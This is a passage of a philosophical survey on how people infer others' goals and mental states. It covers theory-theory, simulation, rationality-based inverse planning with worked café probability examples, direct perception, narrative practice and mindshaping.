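Goldman doubted that people have such a theory. He argued that the laws philosophers have put forward are weak. For example, people who want something and believe that an action will get it often don't act, because they want something else more, or forget, or lose their nerve. Adding "other things being equal" to a law that they will act makes it unclear what the law rules out. Nor has anyone managed to write the laws down, which is strange if we use them all day. Four-year-olds are already quite good at reading people, but they seem too young to learn and apply abstract principles, and few mothers recite such principles to them.

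Defenders of theory-theory usually answer the last two objections by comparing psychology with grammar. Fluent speakers can't state the rules of their language, and few mothers explicitly teach them, yet children follow them. Stich and Nichols add that linguists commonly explain this by an innate mechanism for acquiring language, so anyone who takes the comparison seriously should expect a similar mechanism for psychology. Goldman concedes that theory-theory isn't refuted by the fact that the principles are hidden or by the mystery of how children acquire them.

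Stich and Nichols answer the objection about weak laws by saying that the theory needn't contain laws. It might consist of rules of thumb and typical cases, like our knowledge of cooking or politeness. This protects the view, but only by using the word "theory" very loosely. In *Theory Theory To The Max*, Stich and Nichols admit that they would call almost any collection of beliefs a theory, and contrast this with the view of Gopnik and her colleague Andrew Meltzoff that children's knowledge has the structure of real science. Goldman's objections damage Gopnik and Meltzoff's strict version more than the loose one. But even the loose version implies something simulationists reject, that our predictions depend on what we have learned or been told about people. If so, someone with false information should make false predictions, even about people exactly like herself. Psychologists have tried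 to settle the dispute by looking for such errors.

### Knowing what is relevant

A harder problem is how to apply the theory to a particular case. One platitude is that someone who has been told something knows it. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, point out that this fails if the speaker was joking or lying, or if the listener didn't hear. No list of exceptions would be complete. Similarly, the man outside the café knows about the free tables because he looked in, unless he was looking at his own reflection. An observer can't check every such possibility, and a rule for deciding which ones to check would have exceptions too.

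One reply is to replace the list of laws with adjustable models. The philosopher Heidi Maibom suggests that we have models of how beliefs, desires and actions fit together, and fill them in with whatever we know about the case at hand. A model of someone wanting coffee can include his eyesight if there is a reason to consider it. This describes what people do better than a list of laws does, but it doesn't explain how they notice that there is a reason to consider something like eyesight.

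Simulationists face the same problem. Before the observer can imagine being the man, she has to decide which of his countless beliefs and desires to imagine. Heal thought simulation might avoid this problem, but Apperly and colleagues answer that it leaves the same question open. Neither account therefore solves the problem of relevance, so the problem is not a reason to choose one over the other.

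### Combining theory and simulation

Few writers now think we use only theory or only simulation. Stich and Nichols accepted some simulation as early as 1995, persuaded in part by an example from the psychologist Paul Harris. If you had to predict which sentences other English speakers would call ungrammatical, you would read each one and ask how it sounds to you. Nobody would suppose that you have a second grammar for predicting other people's judgements.

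Stich and Nichols also consider cases like Tom's, who believes that all dogs enjoy watching television. We could work out what he thinks about Fido from a theory of how people reason or, as Goldman suggests, reason from Tom's belief ourselves and attribute the conclusion to him. Stich and Nichols find Goldman's suggestion intriguing and leave the question to experiments. But they insist that both examples concern how we discover what someone believes. We still have to work out his behaviour from his beliefs and desires, and they favour the view that we use a theory to do so.

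The neighbour could combine the methods. Suppose the woman believes the water keeps illness out. He doesn't believe this, but he can reason from her premise as well as she can. If her daughter falls ill, it follows from that premise that one jug was not enough. He can then use what he knows about frightened people to predict that she will now pour two, and that she will be short with anyone who interrupts her.

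Goldman also came to accept a mixture, with simulation as the larger part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that proponents of hybrid accounts still have to say which method is central. For backward inference, a reasonable guess is that we draw most of the candidate purposes from our knowledge about people and use imagination to help test them. This would solve the problem the neighbour had when he tried simulation alone, which was that nothing about the stone suggested a purpose to him.

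More recent accounts include other kinds of knowledge. Spaulding argues that we sort people into social categories before we consider their mental states, and that these categories affect which mental states we consider. A neighbour who sees the woman as devout will think of different purposes from one who sees her as a retired engineer. The observer's goal also matters, since someone who wants to understand her will make more effort than someone who only wants to get past the gate.

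### Why some adults are better at it

Some adults are better at mindreading than others, although they should be about equally good if everyone acquires much the same theory in childhood. Apperly and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 76 longitudinal studies in which children's rank in mindreading was moderately stable over time (a correlation of 0.40). Differences in language and self-control don't fully explain such results, and nobody has identified an advanced concept that the weaker adults lack.

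Apperly and colleagues think the difference lies in how people find and choose among possible interpretations. A mindreader first excludes what can't be true, such as Anna Karenina having opinions about smartphones. The mindreader then thinks of a few thoughts or feelings someone might plausibly have, and picks the most appropriate. What comes to mind and what seems appropriate depend on years of dealing with other people and gradually coming to expect the same things as they do. Apperly and colleagues call this "asynchronous coordination", because people still rely on habits formed with others when they are thinking alone.

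One study asked groups of twenty young adults about a picture of a man with his daughter. With no background, 60% thought he was concentrating on what she was saying, and 20% thought he was worried about some news he had to give her. When the experimenters added that he had invited her out to tell her he was divorcing her mother, 80% thought he was worried. Older adults were more likely to see him as annoyed with her. All the participants presumably had the concepts of worry and annoyance.

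In a larger study, young adults wrote stories about their own social lives and decided which interpretations were correct. The 2,612 adolescents and adults tested did better on stories by writers who resembled them, but resemblance made the least difference for the best mindreaders. This suggests that skill is partly the ability to set aside the interpretations that come most easily in one's own circle.

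A theory-theorist could accept all of this and say that better mindreaders simply know more about people. Some evidence supports this, since people who know more accurately which personality traits go together do better on difficult mindreading tests. Apperly and colleagues agree that such knowledge helps, but doubt that general information can yield a precise reading of one person on one occasion.

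They claim, more contentiously, that a good interpretation in practice is one that a group of people, including the person concerned, would agree on if they had time to discuss it. Without the person concerned, this would be a poor standard. Everyone in the street might agree that the woman is testing a sealant when she is actually keeping a promise. If she joins the discussion and the others believe her, they will probably reach the right answer, but they will have learned her purpose by being told.

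## The view that we assume others act rationally

A theory of how minds work contains many generalisations, and nobody has managed to list them all. Defenders of the rationality account think we rely mostly on a single assumption, that people do what makes sense given what they want and believe.

An observer who sees a man walk past free tables can reason that this would be a poor way to get coffee quickly and a good way to reach the café down the road. She doesn't need to know what coffee drinkers usually do, or to imagine wanting coffee. The rationality account overlaps with the other two. "People usually do what makes sense" is a generalisation about people, and an observer might judge what makes sense by imagining what she would do. But on this account she starts from what the man ought to do, given his aims, rather than from what people tend to do or what she would do herself.

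### Charity and humanity

In the 1970s the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how someone could begin to interpret people whose language nobody has translated. Suppose one of them says the same sentence whenever it starts to rain. The interpreter could guess what the sentence meant if she knew that he believed it was raining, and she could tell what he believed if she knew what the sentence meant, but she starts out knowing neither. Davidson's solution was to assume that the speaker is mostly right about obvious matters and mostly consistent, by her own standards. Philosophers call this the principle of charity, and Davidson thought the interpreter had to follow it. If most of what someone apparently believed was false or contradictory, she should conclude that she had misinterpreted him, or that he had no beliefs to interpret.

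Richard Grandy objected in 1973 that the principle of charity can credit people with truths they have no means of knowing. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and isn't a philosopher. The only guest who really has a martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight. Charity favours the interpretation that makes Paul right, which implies that he is talking about a guest he has never seen. Grandy proposed instead a principle of humanity, which says we should assume that a person's beliefs and desires are connected with each other and with the world much as ours are. Anyone in Paul's place would have taken the water for a martini, so on this principle he is talking about the man in front of him.

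If a man is walking towards a café that closed an hour ago, the principle of charity would lead us to think that he knows it is closed and has another reason for the walk, while the principle of humanity would lead us to think that he hasn't heard. Davidson allowed for mistakes the interpreter can explain, which makes the difference smaller. Humanity is still the better guide here, but we apply it by comparing the man with ourselves, so it depends on likeness just as simulation does. It gives the neighbour of the woman with the jug little help unless he can think of circumstances in which he too would have come to believe that water on a stone keeps illness away.

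### The intentional stance

Dennett turned the assumption of rationality into a strategy for predicting behaviour, which he called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from its circuits or its program, but it is much easier to treat it as a rational player that wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for its best move. Dennett recommends the strategy wherever it works, on people, animals or machines, and philosophers now disagree about whether it works on language models. In Dennett's view, if we can reliably predict something's behaviour this way, there is no further question about whether it really has beliefs and desires.

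Clarke's *Goal Ascription for the A-rational* gives the example of Bob, who wants biscuits and believes there are some in the tin. We expect him to open the tin, but he might be on a diet or think the biscuits belong to someone else. So the observer, like the theory-theorist, has to look for the best explanation of what Bob does. The rationality account takes this to be the explanation that makes the most sense of his action.

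### Infants and detours

The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra think that children assume others act rationally before they understand beliefs and desires. In this "teleological stance", an infant considers only an action, its outcome and the physical situation. She takes the outcome to be the goal if the action is an efficient way of reaching it in that situation. She can expect Bob to reach around a jar for a biscuit without understanding that he sees the jar or wants the biscuit.

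In 1995 Gergely, Csibra and two colleagues showed twelve-month-old infants an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. Once the infants had lost interest, the experimenters removed the barrier. The small circle then either jumped as before, with nothing in its way, or went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had just watched it many times and had never seen the circle go straight. Other infants had first seen the same jump with the barrier out of the circle's path, and they showed no such difference.

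The design is clever because an infant reacting only to novelty would have looked longer at the straight path. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) summarises further studies in which infants between six and twelve months old could infer any one of the goal, the action and the situation from the other two.

Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király reported a better-known result in 2002. Fourteen-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light box by leaning forward and touching it with her forehead. Later, 69% of the infants used their own foreheads if her hands had been free, but only 21% did if she had been holding a blanket around herself with both hands. Gergely and his colleagues thought the infants had worked out that she had no better way to do it when her hands were busy, but must have had some reason to prefer her forehead when they were free.

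Markus Paulus and colleagues offered a simpler explanation in 2011. An infant has to lean on her hands to touch a table with her head, so the infants could make the same movement as the woman who rested her free hands on the table, but not the same movement as the woman in the blanket. In 2012 Miriam Beisert and colleagues suggested that the blanket had just distracted the infants, and they reversed the pattern by changing which details stood out.

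These criticisms don't apply to the detour experiment, which involves neither imitation nor a blanket. But that experiment shows only that infants expect movement towards a goal to be efficient, not that they know people act for reasons.

### Inverse planning

How much sense does an act have to make before it counts in favour of a goal? Dennett and Davidson left this vague. Inverse planning gives an exact answer, starting from Bayes' rule:

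P(goal | act) ∝ P(act | goal) × P(goal)

The left-hand side is the probability that someone has a certain goal, given what he did. It is proportional to the probability that a person with that goal would act this way, multiplied by the probability of the goal before anyone saw him act. To infer the goal, the observer therefore needs to predict how someone with that goal would act. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) explains that the observer can estimate this middle term by imagining how the agent would plan, since the better an act serves the goal, the likelier it should be.

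The usual formula for the middle term is

P(act | goal) ∝ exp(b × utility)

Utility is what the outcome is worth to the agent minus what he gives up to get it. The expression exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. b measures how rational the agent is. If b is large, he nearly always takes the best option. If b is 0, he chooses at random, and if it is negative, he tends to choose options that are worse for him.

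In their 2009 study, Baker and colleagues tested this approach with animations of a figure moving through a simple maze that contained several possible goals. The model gave the figure a penalty of 1 for each step north, south, east or west and √2 for each diagonal step, so a rational agent would take the shortest way round the walls. In one experiment people judged the figure's goal while it was moving, in another they judged afterwards what its goal had been, and in a third they predicted what it would do next. The model is a mathematical version of the teleological stance. It assumes that the figure knows the whole maze, so it needs no separate term for beliefs.

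The study also compared different assumptions about goals. Suppose a woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. An observer who assumes she has had a single fixed goal must treat part of her route as a mistake. Baker and colleagues therefore built one model in which the goal can change and another in which the agent can have subgoals on the way. They concluded that people's judgements fit approximately rational inference, and that people are flexible about the kinds of goals they consider.

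*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added beliefs to the account. A student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. There are Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks, but the campus has only two parking spaces, so at least one truck is always missing. He can see the Korean truck nearby, but he walks past it and round the corner of a building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Sixteen participants watched this, and on average they judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. That truck doesn't appear in the scene, so an observer who assumed that the student's goal was one of the things he walked towards could not have reached this answer.

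The model specifies what the student can see from each place, how that changes his beliefs, and how he plans a route given his beliefs and tastes. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer from his route the tastes and beliefs that best explain it. Baker and colleagues compared this model with one in which the student always knows where the trucks are, one in which walking takes him no effort, and one without mental states, which linked his direction of movement directly to the ratings. The full model predicted people's judgements accurately, and the comparisons showed that it needed to include both his beliefs and the effort of walking.

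This is strong evidence that people expect others to act sensibly, at least in a small world of trucks and walls. But the experimenters fitted b to the participants' answers and told them in advance which trucks there were. The neighbour at the gate has no list of possible goals, and the formula doesn't generate one.

### The two cafés in numbers

Suppose the man in the street is choosing between a near café and a far one. The café he prefers is worth 6 to him and the other is worth 2. The walk subtracts 1 from that value for the near café and 3 for the far one. Before the man moves, the observer thinks he is equally likely to prefer either café.

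If he prefers the far café, going there has a utility of 6 − 3 = 3, and going to the near one has a utility of 2 − 1 = 1. With b = 1, the probability that he walks to the far café is exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(1)), or about 0.88. If he prefers the near café, the utilities are −1 for the far one and 5 for the near one, and the probability that he walks to the far one is only about 0.0025. Since he walks to the far café, the probability that he prefers it is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.0025), or about 0.997.

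| | b = 1 | b = 0 | b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that he walks to the far café if he prefers it | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Chance that he walks there if he prefers the near one | 0.0025 | 0.5 | 0.9975 |
| Probability that he prefers the far café, after he walks there | 0.997 | 0.5 | 0.11 |

The effort of the walk is part of the evidence. If he had stopped at the near café instead, with b = 1, the observer could be only 89% sure that he preferred it, because he might have chosen it to avoid the longer walk. If neither café took any effort to reach, she could be 98% sure of his preference whichever he chose.

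Her prior expectations also matter. If only one person in a hundred prefers the far café, his walk there raises the probability that he prefers it to about 0.78, rather than 0.997.

But the value of b makes the biggest difference. Depending on how rational he is, the same walk is excellent evidence that he prefers the far café, no evidence, or fairly good evidence that he prefers the near one. If the observer thinks b is equally likely to be 1 or −1, she is back at 0.5. She needs to know how rational he is before she can tell what he wants, and so far she has only seen this one walk.

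### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from rationality

If the values in the example are correct, a man who prefers the far café and has b = 1 will go there on about 88 days out of 100, while a man who prefers the near café and has b = −1 will go to the far one on more than 99. She could therefore tell them apart by watching for enough days.

This works only because she already knows how much he dislikes walking and how much he likes coffee. Without that knowledge she can't tell whether b is positive or negative, because b and utility enter the formula only as a product, and the product stays the same if both change sign. For example, suppose the man who prefers the far café had all his likes and dislikes reversed. He would enjoy the walk but hate the coffee so much that the far café would be the worse choice overall. If b were −1, so that he tended to choose what was worse for him, he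 would still go to the far café on 88 days out of 100. Even an unlimited record of his walks couldn't distinguish him from the original man.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this in general. They were interested in programs that learn what people want by watching them. They divide a person into a "reward function", which specifies how good each action is for her in each situation, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. Even if the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation, for any reward function there is some planner that would produce exactly that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is.

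Nobody would take such a planner seriously, and the natural reply is that we should prefer simple explanations. The theory-theorist's observer did this when she chose "He prefers the coffee" because it needed the fewest added assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation, and find that this makes things worse. Applied to the woman with the jug, the following explanations are among the simplest:

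- She wants nothing, and pouring is just what she does.
- At every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing, and she does it.
- At every moment she wants to avoid exactly what she is doing, and she always fails.

Once we have a program that describes her behaviour, each of these explanations adds hardly any length to it. A realistic account adds much more, because it has to specify what she cares about, how her reasoning goes wrong, and how badly. We can't even use simplicity to rule out the exact opposite of the true account, since reversing both her desires and her planner adds almost nothing to the length. Someone who tried to help her based on one of these explanations might do great harm.

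The proof depends on the programming language, because in a contrived language the true explanation might be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also admit that their claim about realistic accounts is a conjecture, since nobody can write one down and measure it, but they give good reasons for it. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. An account of someone's rationality would have to include thousands of such details.

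### Which assumptions would help

People nevertheless constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An observer can't derive these assumptions from behaviour alone, but if she has them, she can learn a lot from behaviour.

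The most common assumption is that b is positive, so that people do what is best for them apart from random slips. Davidson's principle of charity is similar. The assumption works well as long as the slips are random. But if a man buys a cake every time he passes the bakery, and regrets it every time, an observer who makes this assumption will conclude that he wants the cake more than anything else. To avoid this mistake, researchers have built particular weaknesses, such as a preference for immediate rewards, into their model of how the person plans, and inferred the strength of these weaknesses together with the person's goals.

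Another way is to study how someone decides when we already know his goal. A friend could send the man out for a particular kind of coffee a few times and see how well he does. If we assume he decides the same way when the errand is his own, we can infer what he wants from his choices.

The observer can also make assumptions about the goals themselves, for example that people usually like being warm and dislike being ill. Asking the man what he wants is usually quickest, but his answer is another piece of behaviour, and it helps only if the observer assumes that he understood the question and is telling the truth.

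Looking inside the agent might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently, and she matches his bet. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his manner that his hand is better. These opposite goals lead to the same act, but we could tell them apart if we could read the procedure she follows. In the first case she uses the cards and plays on if she will probably win, while in the second she uses Bob's behaviour and plays on if she will probably lose.

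This would settle the question if we knew what each part of the procedure represented. Nothing in Alice's brain is labelled "Bob's behaviour", so we would have to find that out first.

### Whether a believer has to be rational

Jerry Fodor summed up one of Dennett's thoughts by saying that without rationality "any behavior is compatible with any beliefs and desires". Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a precise version of this idea. Davidson and Dennett draw the stronger conclusion that nobody could have beliefs without being at least minimally rational.

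Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, call this the rationality constraint. They reject it, but not on the grounds that people reason badly. There is plenty of evidence of bad reasoning, including a famous experiment in which people see four cards marked A, B, 1 and 2 and have to say which ones to turn over to test the rule that any card with an A on one side has a 1 on the other. Most forget the 2, which would break the rule if it had an A on the back. But defenders of the constraint require only a minimal standard of rationality, and Smithies and colleagues think that even people with delusions meet it.

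Their own argument is a thought experiment about someone who feels completely convinced of something, although his conviction isn't based on evidence and plays no sensible part in what he concludes, says or does. They think he still believes it. They then ask us to imagine that all his beliefs are like this, and finally that everyone in his community is the same. They argue that each case differs only in degree from the one before, so any point we picked for belief to disappear would be arbitrary.

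The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel disagrees about the first step. He thinks believing something also involves being disposed to act and reason accordingly, so a person who only feels convinced doesn't clearly believe it. Smithies and colleagues reply that we ordinarily let sincere assertion settle what someone believes, even when the rest of his behaviour doesn't fit. They take this to show that belief depends on the feeling of conviction the assertion expresses. But it may only show that we give more weight to what people say than to their other behaviour. The man in the thought experiment doesn't express his convictions in any intelligible way, so our usual practice may not support calling them beliefs.

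This dispute matters less for inferring an agent's purpose than one might expect. Smithies and colleagues accept that an outsider couldn't tell what such a man believes. They claim that irrational believers of this kind are conceivable, but that doesn't give an observer a way to interpret one.

Their more important point is that prediction doesn't strictly require rationality. We can explain why a man goes red when his trousers fall down by saying that he is embarrassed, even though blushing isn't rational. We just need to know how embarrassment affects people. The café figures support this. If the observer knows that b is −1, she can be 89% sure that the man who walked to the far café prefers the near one. Her inference fails only if he chooses at random, or if she doesn't know how his desires affect his choices. Dennett is therefore right that an observer has to assume some connection between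 desires and behaviour, but wrong if he thinks it has to be a rational one. Rationality is a sensible default because we usually know nothing about the particular ways a stranger is irrational.

### Recognising goals without assuming rationality

People may recognise some goals too quickly to reason about them. Clarke cites a study of three-month-old babies who straightened their legs or raised their arms when an adult came to pick them up, perhaps within a tenth of a second of the adult's first movement. People take at least that long to identify a speech sound. Experienced tennis players react to the direction of a serve within 127 milliseconds of the start of the server's movement. Clarke suggests that people identify these goals through something more like perception than reasoning. He admits that the players may have been guessing, and that it is hard to tell whether an observer has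 recognised a goal or is only responding to a familiar cue.

Butterfill and Apperly (2016), in *Is Goal Ascription Possible in Minimal Mindreading?*, suggest that when we watch someone reach for a cup, the processes that plan our own movements may represent an outcome, such as grasping the cup, and produce expectations about how the hand will move. If the hand moves differently, the representation of that outcome weakens. They also propose a way to track preferences without reasoning about what makes sense. Each time someone takes a ball when she could have taken a teddy bear, the observer comes to think it more likely that she will take the ball next time.

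An observer who recognises a goal in this way doesn't have to think about rationality. But movement-planning processes search for the best way to do something, so the observer still favours goals that the movement would serve efficiently. Like mirroring, these processes cover only outcomes that bodily movements can bring about directly, so the neighbour could not use them to work out why the woman pours.

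Another objection is that the rationality account makes it too easy to attribute purposes. Suppose a wet stone has a value of 6 to the woman and going to the gate has a value of −1. Pouring the water is then perfectly rational, but we understand her no better. *The practical other* (2018) argues that we make sense of an action by seeing something good about its goal, such as that it would be fun or relieve someone's distress. On this view, we start with the facts that give people reasons to act. We go to the cafeteria because we are hungry and there is food there, and an onlooker can appreciate both facts without using a principle of rationality.

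This view is an improvement because it supplies the assumptions about likely goals that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing. It would rule out the explanation that the woman simply wants to do whatever she is doing. But the paper concedes that in its basic form the view fails when the other person is mistaken or has different values. An observer who relied on it would expect Sally to look in Anne's box, because she has good reason to look there. To predict what Sally will actually do, the observer has to consider how things seem to her. The neighbour would likewise have to find out what the woman thinks is good about a wet stone.

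The value of an action can also depend on who else is involved. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), Alice and Bob walk to a Mexican food truck together and share several dishes. A standard model would explain this by their tastes, since each wanted to try several dishes and sharing was an efficient way to do it. It does not consider that they may have shared because they are close. The paper therefore adds their relationship to the model of how they choose their actions. The observer in this model still watches Alice and Bob from outside.

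## The view that we read purposes through interaction and shared practice

Someone having lunch with Alice and Bob can find out how close they are without analysing their route to the food truck, by making a joke and seeing whether they glance at each other, or by asking how they met. According to Gallagher, in *Understanding Others*, theory-theory and simulation theory both neglect this kind of interaction. They start with a spectator who watches someone behave and has to infer what is going on in that person's hidden mind. Most versions of the rationality account start there too.

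Gallagher thinks we are usually doing something with other people rather than just observing them, and that we respond without trying to explain or predict what they do. He objects that in the usual false-belief test, the child watches Sally and Anne without interacting with them. The child does interact with the experimenter, and does so quite well. Even three-year-olds who give the wrong answer about Sally tend to understand what the experimenter wants them to do.

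### Seeing what someone is doing

The philosopher Max Scheler held that we are directly acquainted with a person's joy in his laughter and his shame in his blushing. He belonged to phenomenology, a tradition that starts from careful descriptions of experience. Gallagher makes the same claim about many intentions. If you reach for a set of keys beside a locked door, I know what you intend as much from the door and the keys as from anything I suppose about your mind. In *Empathy and direct social perception*, Zahavi gives the example of someone running towards the ball on a football field. The ball and the field help make the runner's intention obvious.

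Children seem to recognise intentions like these very early. At 10 or 11 months they can divide a stream of action at the points where one intention ends and another begins. At 18 months, a child who sees an adult struggling with a toy will show him how it works, so she has recognised a purpose that he never achieved. Gallagher concludes that infants need neither theory nor simulation for this, but the experiments show only that the ability appears early and works quickly. Infants might behave in the same way if they looked for the outcome that would make the adult's efforts sensible, as Gergely and Csibra suggest.

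An observer can see that the man in the street is heading somewhere rather than strolling. If a woman in the window of the far café waves and he waves back, the observer can see that he is meeting a friend. But if he is avoiding a former colleague, his walk may not show it. Gallagher and Zahavi accept this, since they claim only that perception tells us a good deal about other people's minds.

### Jacob's critique

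Pierre Jacob argues that we aren't directly acquainted with another person's disgust, because we often have to take the situation into account to recognise a grimace as disgust rather than pain. Zahavi replies that perception can be direct and still depend on context. A surgeon can see that a pointed instrument is a trocar, even though seeing this takes background knowledge. Zahavi reserves "indirect" for cases in which we reason from something else, as when we find painkillers and an empty glass beside someone's bed and conclude that he has been in pain. On his view, seeing the person writhe is direct, and there is no more direct way to learn that someone else is in pain.

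Jacob's other objection is harder to answer. If someone's emotion or intention consists in his behaviour, we return to behaviourism, the doctrine that the mind is nothing more than behaviour and dispositions to behave. If it doesn't, we see only the behaviour and still have to work out the mental state from it.

Zahavi rejects the choice, saying that there is more to affection than an embrace, but that it would be odd to say a mother's embrace "betrays" her affection, as a twitching eye might betray a poker player's nerves. He thinks the embrace has a psychological meaning of its own. If behaviour were just physical movement, like falling snow, it would be hard to see why we look for a psychological explanation of it.

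This seems right about embraces and screams, but it is less convincing for purposes. We can see a house when only its front is in view, and if embracing someone is part of being affectionate, we might see affection in the same way. But the man may have decided at breakfast to go to the far café, and he would have had that purpose even if a phone call had kept him at home. His walk carries out the decision, but it is hard to think of the walk as part of his preference for better coffee, as the front is part of a house. Zahavi himself cites the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who thinks that goals are less closely tied to behaviour than being alive is, and that beliefs may have no natural expression at all.

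Pretence is also a problem, because an actor can writhe exactly like a man in pain. Zahavi answers that such cases are exceptions, and mentions the philosopher Søren Overgaard's suggestion that real and feigned anger are different kinds of behaviour even when every movement is the same. Perhaps they are, but an onlooker who sees the same movements in both cases can't use this difference to tell them apart.

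The two sides also disagree about how much introspection can tell us. Gallagher and Zahavi argue that if we usually understood people by deliberately simulating them, we would notice ourselves doing it, and we rarely do. Jacob replies that simulation may be unconscious. Zahavi points out that Goldman has used introspection to support simulation, but Zahavi also allows that unconscious processes may make direct perception possible. If those processes turned out to be simulations, simulation theory could explain our experience of simply seeing what someone intends.

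Gallagher regards mirror neurons as part of how we perceive an action, not as simulations. They fire automatically, whoever is acting, so they don't involve pretending to be someone else.

### Learning reasons from stories

I can see that you mean to unlock the door without knowing why you are leaving the house at midnight. To explain how we understand such reasons, Gallagher relies on the philosopher Daniel Hutto, who thinks children learn about them through stories. A child who hears "Little Red Riding Hood" learns that the girl takes a basket through the wood because her grandmother is ill, and talks to the wolf because she doesn't know how dangerous he is. In the story, desire, belief and action already fit together, in circumstances that make sense of them. Hutto calls this way of learning "narrative practice", and it continues with the stories people tell about themselves and their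 neighbours.

For everyday purposes, simple scripts are often enough. In a grocery shop I can see at once who the cashier is and what she is doing, and I don't need to know any more about her mind to pay for my shopping.

A theory-theorist could reply that Hutto has described how children learn the theory. Stich and Nichols use the word "theory" so broadly that they can accept everything he says about stories. Stories have one advantage over a list of psychological laws, because they include the circumstances in which a reason makes sense. But the observer still has to notice which story a new case resembles. The man walking past the café could belong to a story about good coffee, an old quarrel or a love affair, so the problem of deciding what is relevant remains.

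### Mindshaping

The accounts discussed so far take people's minds as given and try to explain how an observer finds out what is in them. But people also do a great deal to make themselves and each other easier to understand. The philosopher Matteo Mameli introduced the word "mindshaping" in 2001, and Tadeusz Zawidzki later built a theory of social life around the idea.

Zawidzki (2026), in *What Is Mindshaping?*, starts from the problem that many possible explanations fit the same behaviour (underdetermination), and doesn't see how theory or simulation could overcome it. He thinks we can ignore most of these explanations because the people we meet have usually learned to find the same facts relevant and to prefer the same outcomes as we do. Imitation, teaching and social norms make people more alike, as do the stories they tell about themselves and then try to live up to.

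McGeer (2015) explains the idea in *Mind-making practices* by comparing it to chess. A beginner learns the rules and strategies, and other players correct her mistakes. As she improves, she and her opponents begin to see each other's aims, because they all play by the same rules. If an opponent moves a rook diagonally, she tells him he can't do that rather than trying to work out what private rules he is following.

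McGeer thinks we treat each other similarly outside chess. We share norms about what to believe on given evidence, what to want, and what to do in view of both. When a friend does something odd, we ask him to explain himself, and if the explanation is poor, we expect him to behave differently in future.

This would help to explain why the other methods work as well as they do. If people who grow up together learn to want and think similar things, they will often be alike enough to simulate one another, and will share many of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found an observer needs. *Enculturating folk-psychologists* even claims that successful mindreading results largely from successful mindshaping.

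Jacob doubts that we need mindshaping to make mindreading manageable. In Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, he considers the child who says that Sally will look in the basket. Zawidzki thinks a child who had really mastered the concept of belief would hesitate over other possibilities, such as that someone told Sally about the move while she was away. Jacob replies that the child needn't rule these out, or even think of them. We are entitled to trust our eyes if they are reliable, even if we don't know that they are, and a child may be entitled to her judgement about Sally in the same way.

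Jacob is right that people can reach a reasonable conclusion without eliminating every alternative. But the conclusion is reasonable only if their method is reliable, and Zawidzki could reply that it is reliable because people have grown up to be alike, which Jacob's argument doesn't rule out.

A more serious difficulty is explaining how mindshaping gets started, which Zawidzki calls the main challenge. A father who corrects his daughter's use of a spoon has to know what she is trying to do with it, and that looks like mindreading. According to *Mindshaping* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zawidzki's 2013 book argues that much of what looks like sophisticated mindreading requires only simple assumptions about rational goal-pursuit. The father could perhaps begin with those, since the spoon and the soup make her goal fairly plain. But then mindshaping depends on the kind of reasoning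 that the rationality account describes. *The complementarity of mindshaping and mindreading* (Peters, 2018) concludes that each depends on the other and neither comes first, which seems the most plausible view.

### Someone who knows the practice

Suppose the woman with the jug grew up where people pour water over a stone every morning for their family's dead. A cousin who comes to stay sees at once what she is doing, as we might see that someone is posting a letter. He doesn't have to imagine why anyone would want a wet stone. He may also notice things the neighbour can't, such as a missed step or that she is hurrying. A ritual may be an unusual kind of action, but people who grew up with it can read it as easily as any other.

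The cousin could still be wrong about her. She may no longer care about the dead and be testing a sealant, or she may pour only because her mother-in-law is at the window. Quine compared people who learn the same language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, although the twigs inside grow differently. Similarly, a shared practice can make people behave alike without giving them the same reasons.

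The neighbour doesn't know the practice, but he can ask the woman why she does it, and psychologists have compared asking people with imagining their point of view. McGeer thinks that people who answer such questions are mostly making up their minds, or reconsidering how they made them up before, rather than looking inward and reporting what they find. They then try to live by what they decide. If the woman says, "It's for my mother," she gives herself a reason to pour on her mother's birthday, and the neighbour may fairly be puzzled if she forgets. Her answer may therefore be a better guide to what she will do next than to why she began.

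The question may also change how she behaves. If enough people stop at the gate, she might put flowers beside the stone so that passers-by take it for a memorial. Zawidzki counts this sort of adjustment as mindshaping too, because people fit their behaviour to roles that others recognise.

### Easy cases and hard ones

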